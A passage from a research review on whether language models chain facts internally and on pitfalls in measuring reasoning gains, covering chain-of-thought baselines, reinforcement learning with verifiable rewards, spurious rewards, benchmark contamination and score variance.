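Wang and colleagues explain this by how much the network has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, the training data includes 273,600 two-hop examples, so a network that memorizes everything stores about 314,000 items. A network that chains facts stores the 40,000 single facts and at most one more copy of each, so no more than 80,000 items. Training included weight decay, which penalizes large parameters and so eventually favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay made the network generalize sooner, as expected if this explanation is correct.

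The model needs the second copy because information passes through its layers only once. The researchers altered activations, observed how the answer changed, and found that the first five layers identified the bridge entity and the last three looked up the second fact. The last three layers can look up only facts stored in them, and training pushes a fact into those layers only if it has served as a second hop.

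The same kind of network succeeded at comparing two entities on an attribute such as age, even when the facts had appeared only individually in training. This task involves looking up two facts at the same time rather than one after the other. The early layers could find both, so the network didn't need a second copy of the facts. This may also be why the models in the January 2026 test were better at adding separately recalled numbers than at chaining facts.

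### Longer chains

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the test to three and four hops. They trained a model with the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on data about 500 invented people with 20 relations each. They chose the held-out test questions at random, so every hop had almost certainly appeared in other training questions. The table gives the smallest training set they tried that brought accuracy above 80%.

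| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Accuracy | Accuracy with half as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | Not tested |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 100% | 6.3% |

The paper's headline result is that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. The evidence covers only three chain lengths and a coarse set of training sizes, but the tenfold increases in required data are hard to mistake. The required share of all possible questions fell from a half to an eighth, so the network did not succeed simply by memorizing.

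The models needed so much training data mainly because relations could be combined in so many ways. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. Teaching shorter chains first also reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from two million to 100,000, not counting the easier questions. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less.

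The network worked through its chains layer by layer. Disturbing its representation of the first bridge entity mattered most in the first layer, the second mainly in the next two layers, and so on. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L:

L ≥ k/(8pdH)

Here k is the number of hops, p the numerical precision in bits, d the number of hidden units and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof concerns the worst possible set of relations and assumes that the starting entity does not affect where the network attends.

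The bound grows linearly with k but is very loose. With 16-bit precision, 768 hidden units and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem does not rule out answering a four-hop question with a single layer. The activation experiments are better evidence that longer chains use more layers in practice.

### Which hop has to be seen

Ye and colleagues separated the two hops that Wang and colleagues had tested together. Their network first memorized its training data, then learned to answer questions with both hops seen, and much later learned to handle an unseen first hop, but it never learned to handle an unseen second hop. To check this, they kept some facts in the training data on their own and as first hops, but removed them as second hops. The network then failed on exactly the questions that needed those facts as the second hop.

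*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry after 3.5 million training steps. Accuracy reached 100% when both hops were seen and more than 80% when only the first was unseen, but stayed near zero whenever the second was unseen.

Zhang and colleagues write that models "generalize reliably" when the first hop is unseen, whereas Ye and colleagues call this success "illusory". The two papers agree on much of the mechanism. Even if Ada's boss is an unseen first hop, seen facts also lead to Ben, and training gradually gives Ben the same internal representation whichever fact leads to him. The later layers can then process Ben as usual.

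Ye and colleagues object that the network benefits from the new fact's overlap with seen facts and has not learned to use new facts as a first hop in general. The success disappeared when they removed the single statements of the seen facts, and also when they reduced the share of seen facts from 80% to 50%. The network did generalize by the behavioural definition, since it answered new questions correctly, so calling its success "illusory" makes sense only as a judgment about the mechanism. But the success depended on the training mixture, which is a good reason not to call it reliable.

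Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on the second hop to what the later layers are trained to do. When the network processes "Ben's doctor", its early layers already retrieve Cleo, and the later layers only have to convert that result into an output. A simple linear formula predicted what the later layers did on single facts almost perfectly, but fitted two-hop questions less well. When the researchers prevented the last three layers from attending to earlier tokens, single-fact accuracy barely fell, while two-hop accuracy dropped to nearly zero. Training on "Ben's doctor is Cleo" alone therefore does not teach the later layers to look up Ben's doctor from an internal representation of Ben.

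If this explanation is right, training the later layers on that lookup should fix the failure. Zhang and colleagues trained those layers on the unseen facts, presented as internal representations, and accuracy rose substantially with no new two-hop examples.

Zhang and colleagues then used a looped network, in which the last four layers share their parameters with the first four, so that both halves can use the same stored facts. Wang and colleagues had already found that such sharing helped with unseen facts. In the main results, the looped network scored 97% with an unseen second hop and 84% with neither hop seen, but the second figure is about 60% in an appendix. Some of this difference may be due to the number of layers, since deeper looped networks did better. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a looped GPT-style network scored 79% with an unseen second hop and 66% with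 neither hop seen.

Changing the training data can also solve the problem without looping. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) kept the ordinary design but showed the network each individual fact a second time, with a placeholder token that moved the fact to the position where a second hop would occur. In a world of 200 entities, the network then learned to answer questions whose facts had never appeared in any two-hop example.

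The repair worked only if the training data included two-hop examples and the seen facts also appeared in the new format, which presumably connected the format to those examples. In a larger world, presenting only some of the unseen facts in the new format did not help. The result still disproves the strongest interpretation of the earlier failures, that an ordinary transformer can chain only facts that appeared in its two-hop training examples.

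### Invented people in ordinary sentences

Most of these experiments used artificial symbols. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) used English biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The pretraining text included single facts about everyone, but two-hop text about only one group, with the other group held out. Each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own group, so in questions about held-out people, neither hop had appeared in two-hop text.

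When trained without two-hop text, the model recalled 97% of single facts about the held-out people but answered about 1% of two-hop questions correctly. Adding two-hop text about the exposed group raised two-hop accuracy for that group to as much as 76%, depending on the format, but accuracy for the held-out group never rose above 2%.

| Two-hop text in pretraining | Exposed people | Held-out people |
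|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the bridge entity | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that omit it | 54% | 1% |
| Fact lists that omit it | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and fact lists of both kinds | 76% | 1% |

The 76% is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but pretraining had included two-hop text about the same people, so the model may have gotten some answers right by recalling combinations it had read. The researchers suspect that the model learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable procedure, and three-hop accuracy stayed at 1%. Their conclusion that exposure is necessary holds for the nine data mixtures they tried, but Venuto and Venuto later found a mixture that worked without exposure, though in a much simpler world.

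Allen-Zhu put the facts in the prompt, so the models did not have to recall them from training. He pretrained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of ordinary text. Each prompt stated the birth years of three people and then linked other people to them. For example, a prompt might give Ann's birth year and then say that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The model had to complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year.

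Guessing scores 33.3% because there are three years to choose from. Transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt contained 500 unrelated tokens. None of the other models reliably beat guessing.

The models could read both facts, so it doesn't matter whether they had seen them in training. The failure suggests that a model of this size barely learns to chain facts from a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Allen-Zhu expects larger models may learn to do it, and recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining. He tested the models before any fine-tuning, so the results don't show what later training could add.

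### Inside ordinary language models

Experiments on pretrained models also suggest that failures arise at the second hop. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) found that models identify the bridge entity in early layers and begin the second hop only later, when the remaining layers may no longer hold the fact they need. The researchers copied a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that more layers could process it. Venuto and Venuto report that this recovered the right answer to up to 66% of the questions the models had failed. That figure counts a question as recovered if any attempted copy worked, so, like pass@k, it shows what the model can do, not how often it would succeed unaided.

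The order of the steps is less clear in longer chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions with up to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. They copied internal representations into a separate prompt to see which entities the model would name from them. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. If the model worked strictly hop by hop, the bridge entity should become readable first.

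Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall many related facts in parallel and then select an answer. But in GPT-J, the final answer did not come ahead of the first bridge entity on average, and neither model showed an inversion on two-hop questions. An entity can also be readable without being used. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the bridge entity was readable 92% of the time while the network was still only memorizing. The inversion is therefore evidence against a strict sequence in long chains, but it doesn't contradict the two-hop mechanism that Wang and colleagues found.

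A network can also use a chain and a shortcut for the same question, so asking which one it used can present a false choice. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. One route led from Dallas through an internal representation of Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. A second route led straight from Dallas to Austin.

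### Sorting the results by hop

The table sorts the from-scratch results, and the fine-tuning results of Balesni and colleagues, by which hops had appeared in two-hop training examples. The comparison is original to this report. A dash means the experiment has no clear result for that case.

| Experiment | Both hops seen | Only second seen | Only first seen | Neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Nearly 100% | – | – | 0% |
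| Yao and colleagues, two hops | 99.9% | – | – | – |
| Ye and colleagues | Success | Success if 80% of facts were seen, failure at 50% | Failure | Failure |
| Zhang and colleagues, ordinary network | 100% | Over 80% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, looped network | 100% | 80% to 97% | 97% | 60% to 84% |
| Johnston and colleagues | Success | Failure | Failure | – |
| Karmim and colleagues | Up to 76% | – | – | 1% to 2% |
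| Venuto and Venuto, facts repeated in second position | Success | – | – | Success |
| Balesni and colleagues, two invented facts in separate documents | – | – | – | Chance |
| Balesni and colleagues, invented first fact and real second fact | – | About 20% | – | – |

The last placement assumes that pretraining text used a well-known fact, such as who created Scala, as the second step of some longer description. This is probably true, but the experiment did not test it.

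Several contradictions disappear once the results are sorted this way. Yao and colleagues reported that models learn to chain facts, while Karmim and colleagues reported that they never do for held-out people. The findings differ because the first team tested seen hops and the second tested unseen ones. Wang and colleagues' models failed completely on unseen facts, which is compatible with the later success on unseen first hops because their test left both hops unseen. The two fine-tuning results also fit, since Balesni and colleagues' models failed when both facts were new and partly succeeded when only the first was. If the pattern holds, models should fail on the untried combination of a real first fact and an invented second one.

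The disagreement over an unseen first hop remains. Johnston and colleagues trained networks with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on facts about invented people. They removed one component at a time, such as a particular person's mother as a first hop, from all two-hop examples, but still taught it as a separate fact. The networks answered new two-hop questions when every component had appeared in the two-hop examples, but failed whenever a component of either hop had been removed.

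Their other evidence is consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings. They estimated how much information the networks had stored and compared it with what different methods would require. For 1,000 people with 17 relations each, one copy of the facts takes about 170,000 bits and two copies 340,000, while memorizing every two-hop answer separately takes 2.9 million. At roughly 2 bits per parameter, a network with 250,000 parameters can store two copies but not all the answers. Across their experiments, two copies fitted the estimates best. But probes could not distinguish the networks that chained facts from those that memorized answers, so failing to find a bridge entity with a probe is weak evidence that a network isn't chaining.

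The conflict is more likely to come from network size than from short training, since Johnston and colleagues typically trained for about ten million steps. Zhang and colleagues' network had over 50 million parameters for 40,000 facts, while many of Johnston and colleagues' networks were close to the limit of what they could store. A network with no spare capacity might never form the shared representations it needs to handle an unseen first hop. The share of seen facts could matter too, as it did for Ye and colleagues. None of these studies varied both network size and the share of seen facts, so the conflict remains unresolved.

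Frontier models do better than these failures would suggest. Gemini 3 Pro answered up to 60% of two-hop questions that linked real facts by a number, but those facts may have served as second hops in many other sentences in its training data. The same explanation would fit the SOCRATES results, where models did far better when the bridge entity was a country than when it was a year, if ordinary text more often continues from a country to a further fact. Frontier models would then be succeeding mostly on facts they had already seen used as second hops, as small networks do.

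That explanation can't account for Allen-Zhu's result, because his models had both facts in the prompt. With facts in its prompt, Balesni and colleagues' Llama 3 8B beat chance, and the three models that Detkov and colleagues report in detail chained two facts every time. Llama 3 8B is no larger than Allen-Zhu's biggest models but was trained on far more text, so size alone cannot explain the difference. Training on more text may teach models to chain facts, and later training may improve this further. It is still unknown whether frontier models can also chain a fact that appeared only by itself in their training data, because none of these experiments pretrained a model of that size while keeping chosen facts out of every two-hop context.

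## Baselines and the measured gain from reasoning

Models usually answer two-hop questions better when they write out their steps. To say how much better, a researcher has to subtract:

gain = score with the method − score without it

The baseline is a model's score without the reasoning method being tested. Researchers often measure it less carefully than the score they want to highlight. A badly chosen baseline can reverse a finding even if every score is correct.

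Suppose that model A gets 80% of a set of questions right with chain-of-thought, and model B gets 70%. When they answer without writing out any steps, A scores 40% and B scores 45%, so chain-of-thought adds 40 points for A and 25 for B. Now suppose a tester tries to measure this baseline by asking both models to answer immediately. B complies, but A still writes out its steps on three-quarters of the questions and scores 70%. The tester therefore measures a gain of 10 points for A and 25 for B, and wrongly concludes that B benefits more from chain-of-thought.

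### Who benefits from chain-of-thought

Some researchers have reported that chain-of-thought helps large models and hurts small ones, while others have reported that it most helps models that don't reason unprompted, which are often older or smaller. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) suggest that the baseline may explain this disagreement. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in writing when it was supposed to answer directly.

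The researchers gave 29 open models, with up to 35 billion parameters, the same questions in three conditions. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The *requested baseline* prompt asked for only the final answer. In the *forced baseline*, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let the model add at most 16 tokens. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language).

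The models often did not follow the request. They wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the questions in each mathematics set and on 32% in BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share of long answers ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Even when the prompt told them not to show any working under any circumstances, they gave long answers a third of the time.

Some long answers only restated the question, but about two-thirds of the long answers in mathematics contained a real reasoning step. When models were asked for a direct answer on MATH-500 but gave a long one, they were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, they scored 17.7% with forced answers and 46.9% with chain-of-thought, so the supposedly direct answers already had about 70% of the gain from chain-of-thought.

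The effect was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model run with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought raised its MATH-500 score by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 over the forced one. A researcher could conclude from the first number that the best models hardly need chain-of-thought, or from the second that they depend on it heavily.

Ariel and colleagues also compared every pair of open models to see which gained more from reasoning. Switching the baseline reversed the order for about a fifth of the pairs in each mathematics set and 18% in BIG-Bench Hard. Changing the prompt template while keeping the same baseline left 92% to 96% of pairs in the same order.

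They propose a simple correction. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, F its accuracy with forced answers, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then

requested accuracy ≈ wC + (1 − w)F

and subtracting this from C gives

gain over the requested baseline ≈ (1 − w)(C − F)

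In the invented example, Model A has a w of 0.75, which reduces its gain from 40 points to 10. Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions, so the formula predicts a gain of about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The correction reduced the number of open-model pairs in the wrong order on MATH-500 from 84 to 24, out of 406.

The formula failed on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The researchers had held this set back until they finished the other analyses, which makes it a fair test. Many HotpotQA answers are long names, so a long reply is not evidence of reasoning. Chain-of-thought also added a median of only 0.7 points, and tiny differences were enough to change the models' ranking.

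The right baseline depends on the purpose of the measurement. A company that will ask its model for a short answer, and accept whatever it writes, should measure the gain over the requested baseline. The forced baseline is better for finding out what written reasoning contributes, though cutting a reply short can disturb a model in other ways. Published claims that use different baselines can't be compared. On MATH-500, the claim that larger models benefit more held in seven of eight model series under the requested baseline but in only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six under the requested baseline and all eight under the forced one.

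Whether examples helped also depended on the baseline. On GSM8K, showing models five questions with bare answers lowered their accuracy on requested answers by 5.7 points on average but raised their accuracy on forced answers by 2.9. The examples cut the share of long requested answers from 44% to 4%, so they taught the models to skip the reasoning that had been helping them.

### One prompt for two kinds of model

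Giving two models the same prompt can put one of them at a disadvantage. A *base model* has only been through pretraining, which teaches it to continue text. An *instruction-tuned* model has also been trained to answer requests, usually inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that adding the official template sharply lowered the MATH-500 scores of two Qwen base models. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that leaving templates out lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models.

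A tester who wants to know what each model can do should let each use the format that suits it. Hochlehnert and colleagues similarly recommend tuning sampling settings for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks. The choice of format matters especially in reinforcement learning research, where the "before" model is often a base model and the "after" model has had thousands of chances to practise the test format.

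### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The method works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and it was central to the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 in 2024. RLVR clearly raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve.

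To test this, they compare pass@k before and after training. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. In practice nobody knows p. Researchers draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

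where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer.

A hypothetical test of 100 problems shows how the comparison can reverse. The base model has a 30% chance of solving each of 50 problems, a 2% chance of solving each of another 30, and no chance of solving the last 20. Training raises the 30% chance to 70%, but the model can no longer solve 15 of the 30 problems that had a 2% chance.

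| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| 64 | 71.8% | 60.9% |
| 256 | 79.8% | 64.9% |

Someone who needs one good answer should choose the trained model. Someone who can check 256 answers automatically should choose the base model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported that trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each, but base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew to tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. One experiment followed Qwen2.5-7B through training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and tested it on 821 competition problems it had not trained on.

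| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They also compared which problems the models could solve. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model solved 23 with repeated attempts and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. They concluded that the abilities of trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model".

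Their own results contain exceptions. In a list of solved programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not. On MATH-500, models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning methods they compared were still 0.2 to 1.2 points ahead of the base model at k = 256. That test was nearly saturated, and longer training erased the lead, but the results still describe a tendency, so "bounded" is too strong.

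A high k also gives credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used. They therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. They found at least one sound solution from the base model for five of the six problems they could judge, and from the trained model for four of six. Guessing is less of a concern for the programming results, which followed the same trend, because a random guess will almost never pass a set of software tests.

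Yue and colleagues gave both models the same instructions and no worked examples. This put the base model at a disadvantage, because base models often produce badly formatted answers without examples. The disadvantage probably exaggerated the gain at k = 1, and it makes the base model's better result at large k more convincing.

Training a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, called *distillation*, can take it past its base model's limit. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat the base model at every k.

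### Longer training and harder problems

The ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project replied that sufficiently long training can expand what a model solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, also mention evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can do this. Pass@256 fell throughout Yue and colleagues' longest run, so length alone is not enough, and careful control must matter at least as much. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much larger training runs would eventually overtake the base model.

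Their pattern has held up in later work. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), ordinary GRPO again beat the base model at small k, then lost its lead as k rose to 256. But Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that a falling pass@256 does not prove that a model has learned nothing new.

In typical training, a model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, a reasonable estimate of the model's success rate on that problem is 1/8, which makes the chance of failing 256 times in a row (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Pass@256 for that problem is practically 100%, so more training on it can't raise the score. That training can still concentrate the model on a few solutions and make it lose rare solutions to other problems. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised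 average pass@1 on two tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The total can therefore hide real gains. If the trained model in the invented example also learned to solve five of the 20 problems that the base model never solved, its pass@256 would rise to about 70%, still well below the base model's 80%. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real training, where the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times but failed a larger number that the base model had solved.

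Some of that movement is luck. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts in a batch, so a problem can look impossible in one batch and solvable in the next without any learning. In their other, more persuasive experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

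Many training methods learn nothing from such problems. GRPO gives each attempt a score called its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai and colleagues point out that the hardest problems, from which a model would have most to learn, therefore contribute nothing. Chen and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1, which presumably let their model learn to avoid its mistakes.

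Cai and colleagues had a teacher write solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the model's limit, trained the model on them, then continued with reinforcement learning. They repeated this for three rounds. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method improves models, but the result is weak evidence against Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a teacher can supply new solutions.

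*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) questions the contrast between learning something new and becoming more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time. It solves the whole problem in 0.08% of attempts, so 256 attempts would probably all fail. If training raises accuracy on each step to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, yet it now solves a problem that had seemed out of reach. Multiplying step accuracies in this way can also make a steady gain look like a sudden ability when answers are scored by exact match.

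That model has gained an ability by the behavioural definition, but may not have by a mechanistic one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) takes the mechanistic view and concludes that this training changes which outputs a model tends to produce but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. That finding is compatible with Chen and colleagues' evidence that some problems become solvable for the first time.

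### Gains from random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, the rewards might not need to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before this training.

| What the training rewarded | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
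| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Attempts chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Such uninformative rewards almost never helped Llama and OLMo models.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code in its answers, though it had no way to run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. It got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training.

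Random rewards can strengthen a habit because GRPO limits, or *clips*, how far one update can move the probability of a token. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, so clipping never restricts its rise. Random pushes up and down would otherwise cancel on average, but clipping makes them favour tokens that were already likely. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the gains no longer appeared reliably. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also stress that claims about reasoning can depend on the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm.

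Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a simpler objection, that the starting score was too low. They examined seven well-known papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the models before training than official releases or standardised tests did. Hochlehnert and colleagues, including Prabhu, had measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500. With that baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 to 14.2.

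That subtraction mixes two test procedures, and the better procedure might have raised the trained models' scores too. Measuring the true gain requires testing both models the same way, each with suitable settings. Still, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team that ran the random-reward experiments, gives the objection strong support. It reports that adding a piece of irrelevant text to the question raised the same model's score by 19.4 points. Training with random rewards had raised the score over the default prompt by only two points more than that.

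Correct rewards took the model about 10 points higher than the irrelevant text did. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, models trained with correct rewards also kept a clear lead over the base model on MATH-500. In the first abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues suggested that training was surfacing useful reasoning from pretraining. In the February 2026 abstract, they say they believe the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

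### Test questions in the training data

Wu and colleagues suspected *contamination*, meaning that the Qwen model's training data included test questions or their answers. To check, they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue it.

| | Rest of the question reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
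| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, newer test | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, newer test | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The top row is hard to explain without contamination, since nobody can work out the missing 40% of a question from the rest. The newer test, LiveMathBench, came out after the Qwen model, and on it Qwen did no better than Llama at completing questions.

Wu and colleagues next trained the Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic that it could not have seen. Rewards for correct answers improved it steadily, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers soon ruined its performance. They conclude that random rewards had raised its MATH-500 scores by prompting it to recall memorised answers.

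The experiment shows that random rewards don't help on this new arithmetic, but it differed from the tests on competition problems in more than contamination. The new problems were long sums, and the researchers gave partial credit for close answers instead of marking them right or wrong. Shao and colleagues also report that the Qwen model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. Memorised answers can't explain this, but the model may also have memorised methods for particular kinds of problem. That would fit with how it stopped writing code when they retold the problems with a different story.

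*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the network, but it assumes contamination instead of testing for it, because it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training data that its researchers believe is free of overlap, and mainly links random rewards under clipping to changes in how varied the model's choices are.

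Newer questions give the clearest comparison. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which postdates the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Contamination also affects the dispute over pass@k. If a base model can recall an answer once in 256 attempts, it passes even if it can't solve the problem. Yue and colleagues used MATH-500 and AIME 2024 with Qwen models, so some of the base models' success at large k may come from memory. On the new arithmetic, Wu and colleagues' trained Qwen model beat the best of 16 attempts by the original, though a Llama model did not. This is some evidence that training can add more than reliability when memory can't help, although 16 attempts are far fewer than 256.

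### Thirty questions

AIME has only 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that gets about half of them right, the standard error of a single run is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091

or about 9 points. A score of 50% is therefore compatible with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 32% to 68%. Repeating the test with new seeds averages out luck in the answers, but not luck in which 30 questions the examiners chose. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of that second kind of luck.

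Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest on small tests. They recommend at least ten runs for such small tests. An average over runs doesn't show how consistently a model answers a particular question.

Scores also depend on the hardware, software and settings used to run the test. One model's average AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Two evaluation programs gave the same score of 26.6% for one model, but 22.2% and 17.7% for another. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, could shift scores by up to 15 points. Many reported gains were no larger than this.

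They then retested published models with the same software and hardware, choosing the sampling settings and prompt format for each model. The table gives some of these models' scores, averaged over ten runs for AIME and three for MATH-500.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| The same, trained further as Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
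| The same, trained further as DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| The same, trained further as Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. Most other attempts to improve the distilled DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning also had little effect. DeepScaleR was the exception, gaining about 8 points on both years of AIME.

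Reinforcement learning improved the Qwen base model, but the measured gain depends on the baseline. On MATH-500, Oat-Zero scored 15 points above the base model and 3.5 points below Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Its 7-point gain on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues call overfitting. Contamination could contribute. When Wu and colleagues gave the Qwen base model the first 60% of each question, it completed 20% of the AIME 2024 questions and none of the AIME 2025 questions.

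Fine-tuning on reasoning written by larger models gave steadier improvements, including on AIME 2025, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' result for distillation. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss in pass@k after reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with Yue and colleagues' findings, but Hochlehnert and colleagues tested only up to k = 10, and in the invented example the two models are still almost level at eight attempts. DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points at one attempt to 0.2 at ten, as it would if the curves were about to cross.

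## Answer formats, definitions and the dispute over planning

The answer to a competition mathematics problem is a single number, so a model can make a mistake in its working, correct it and still get full marks. A planning puzzle usually requires every move in order, and one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. The answer format therefore strongly affects whether models appear able to plan.

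The dispute over planning also depends on what the word means. Planning can mean solving puzzles, looking ahead inside the network, or writing out a plan that then guides the answer. A model could do any one of these without the others.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

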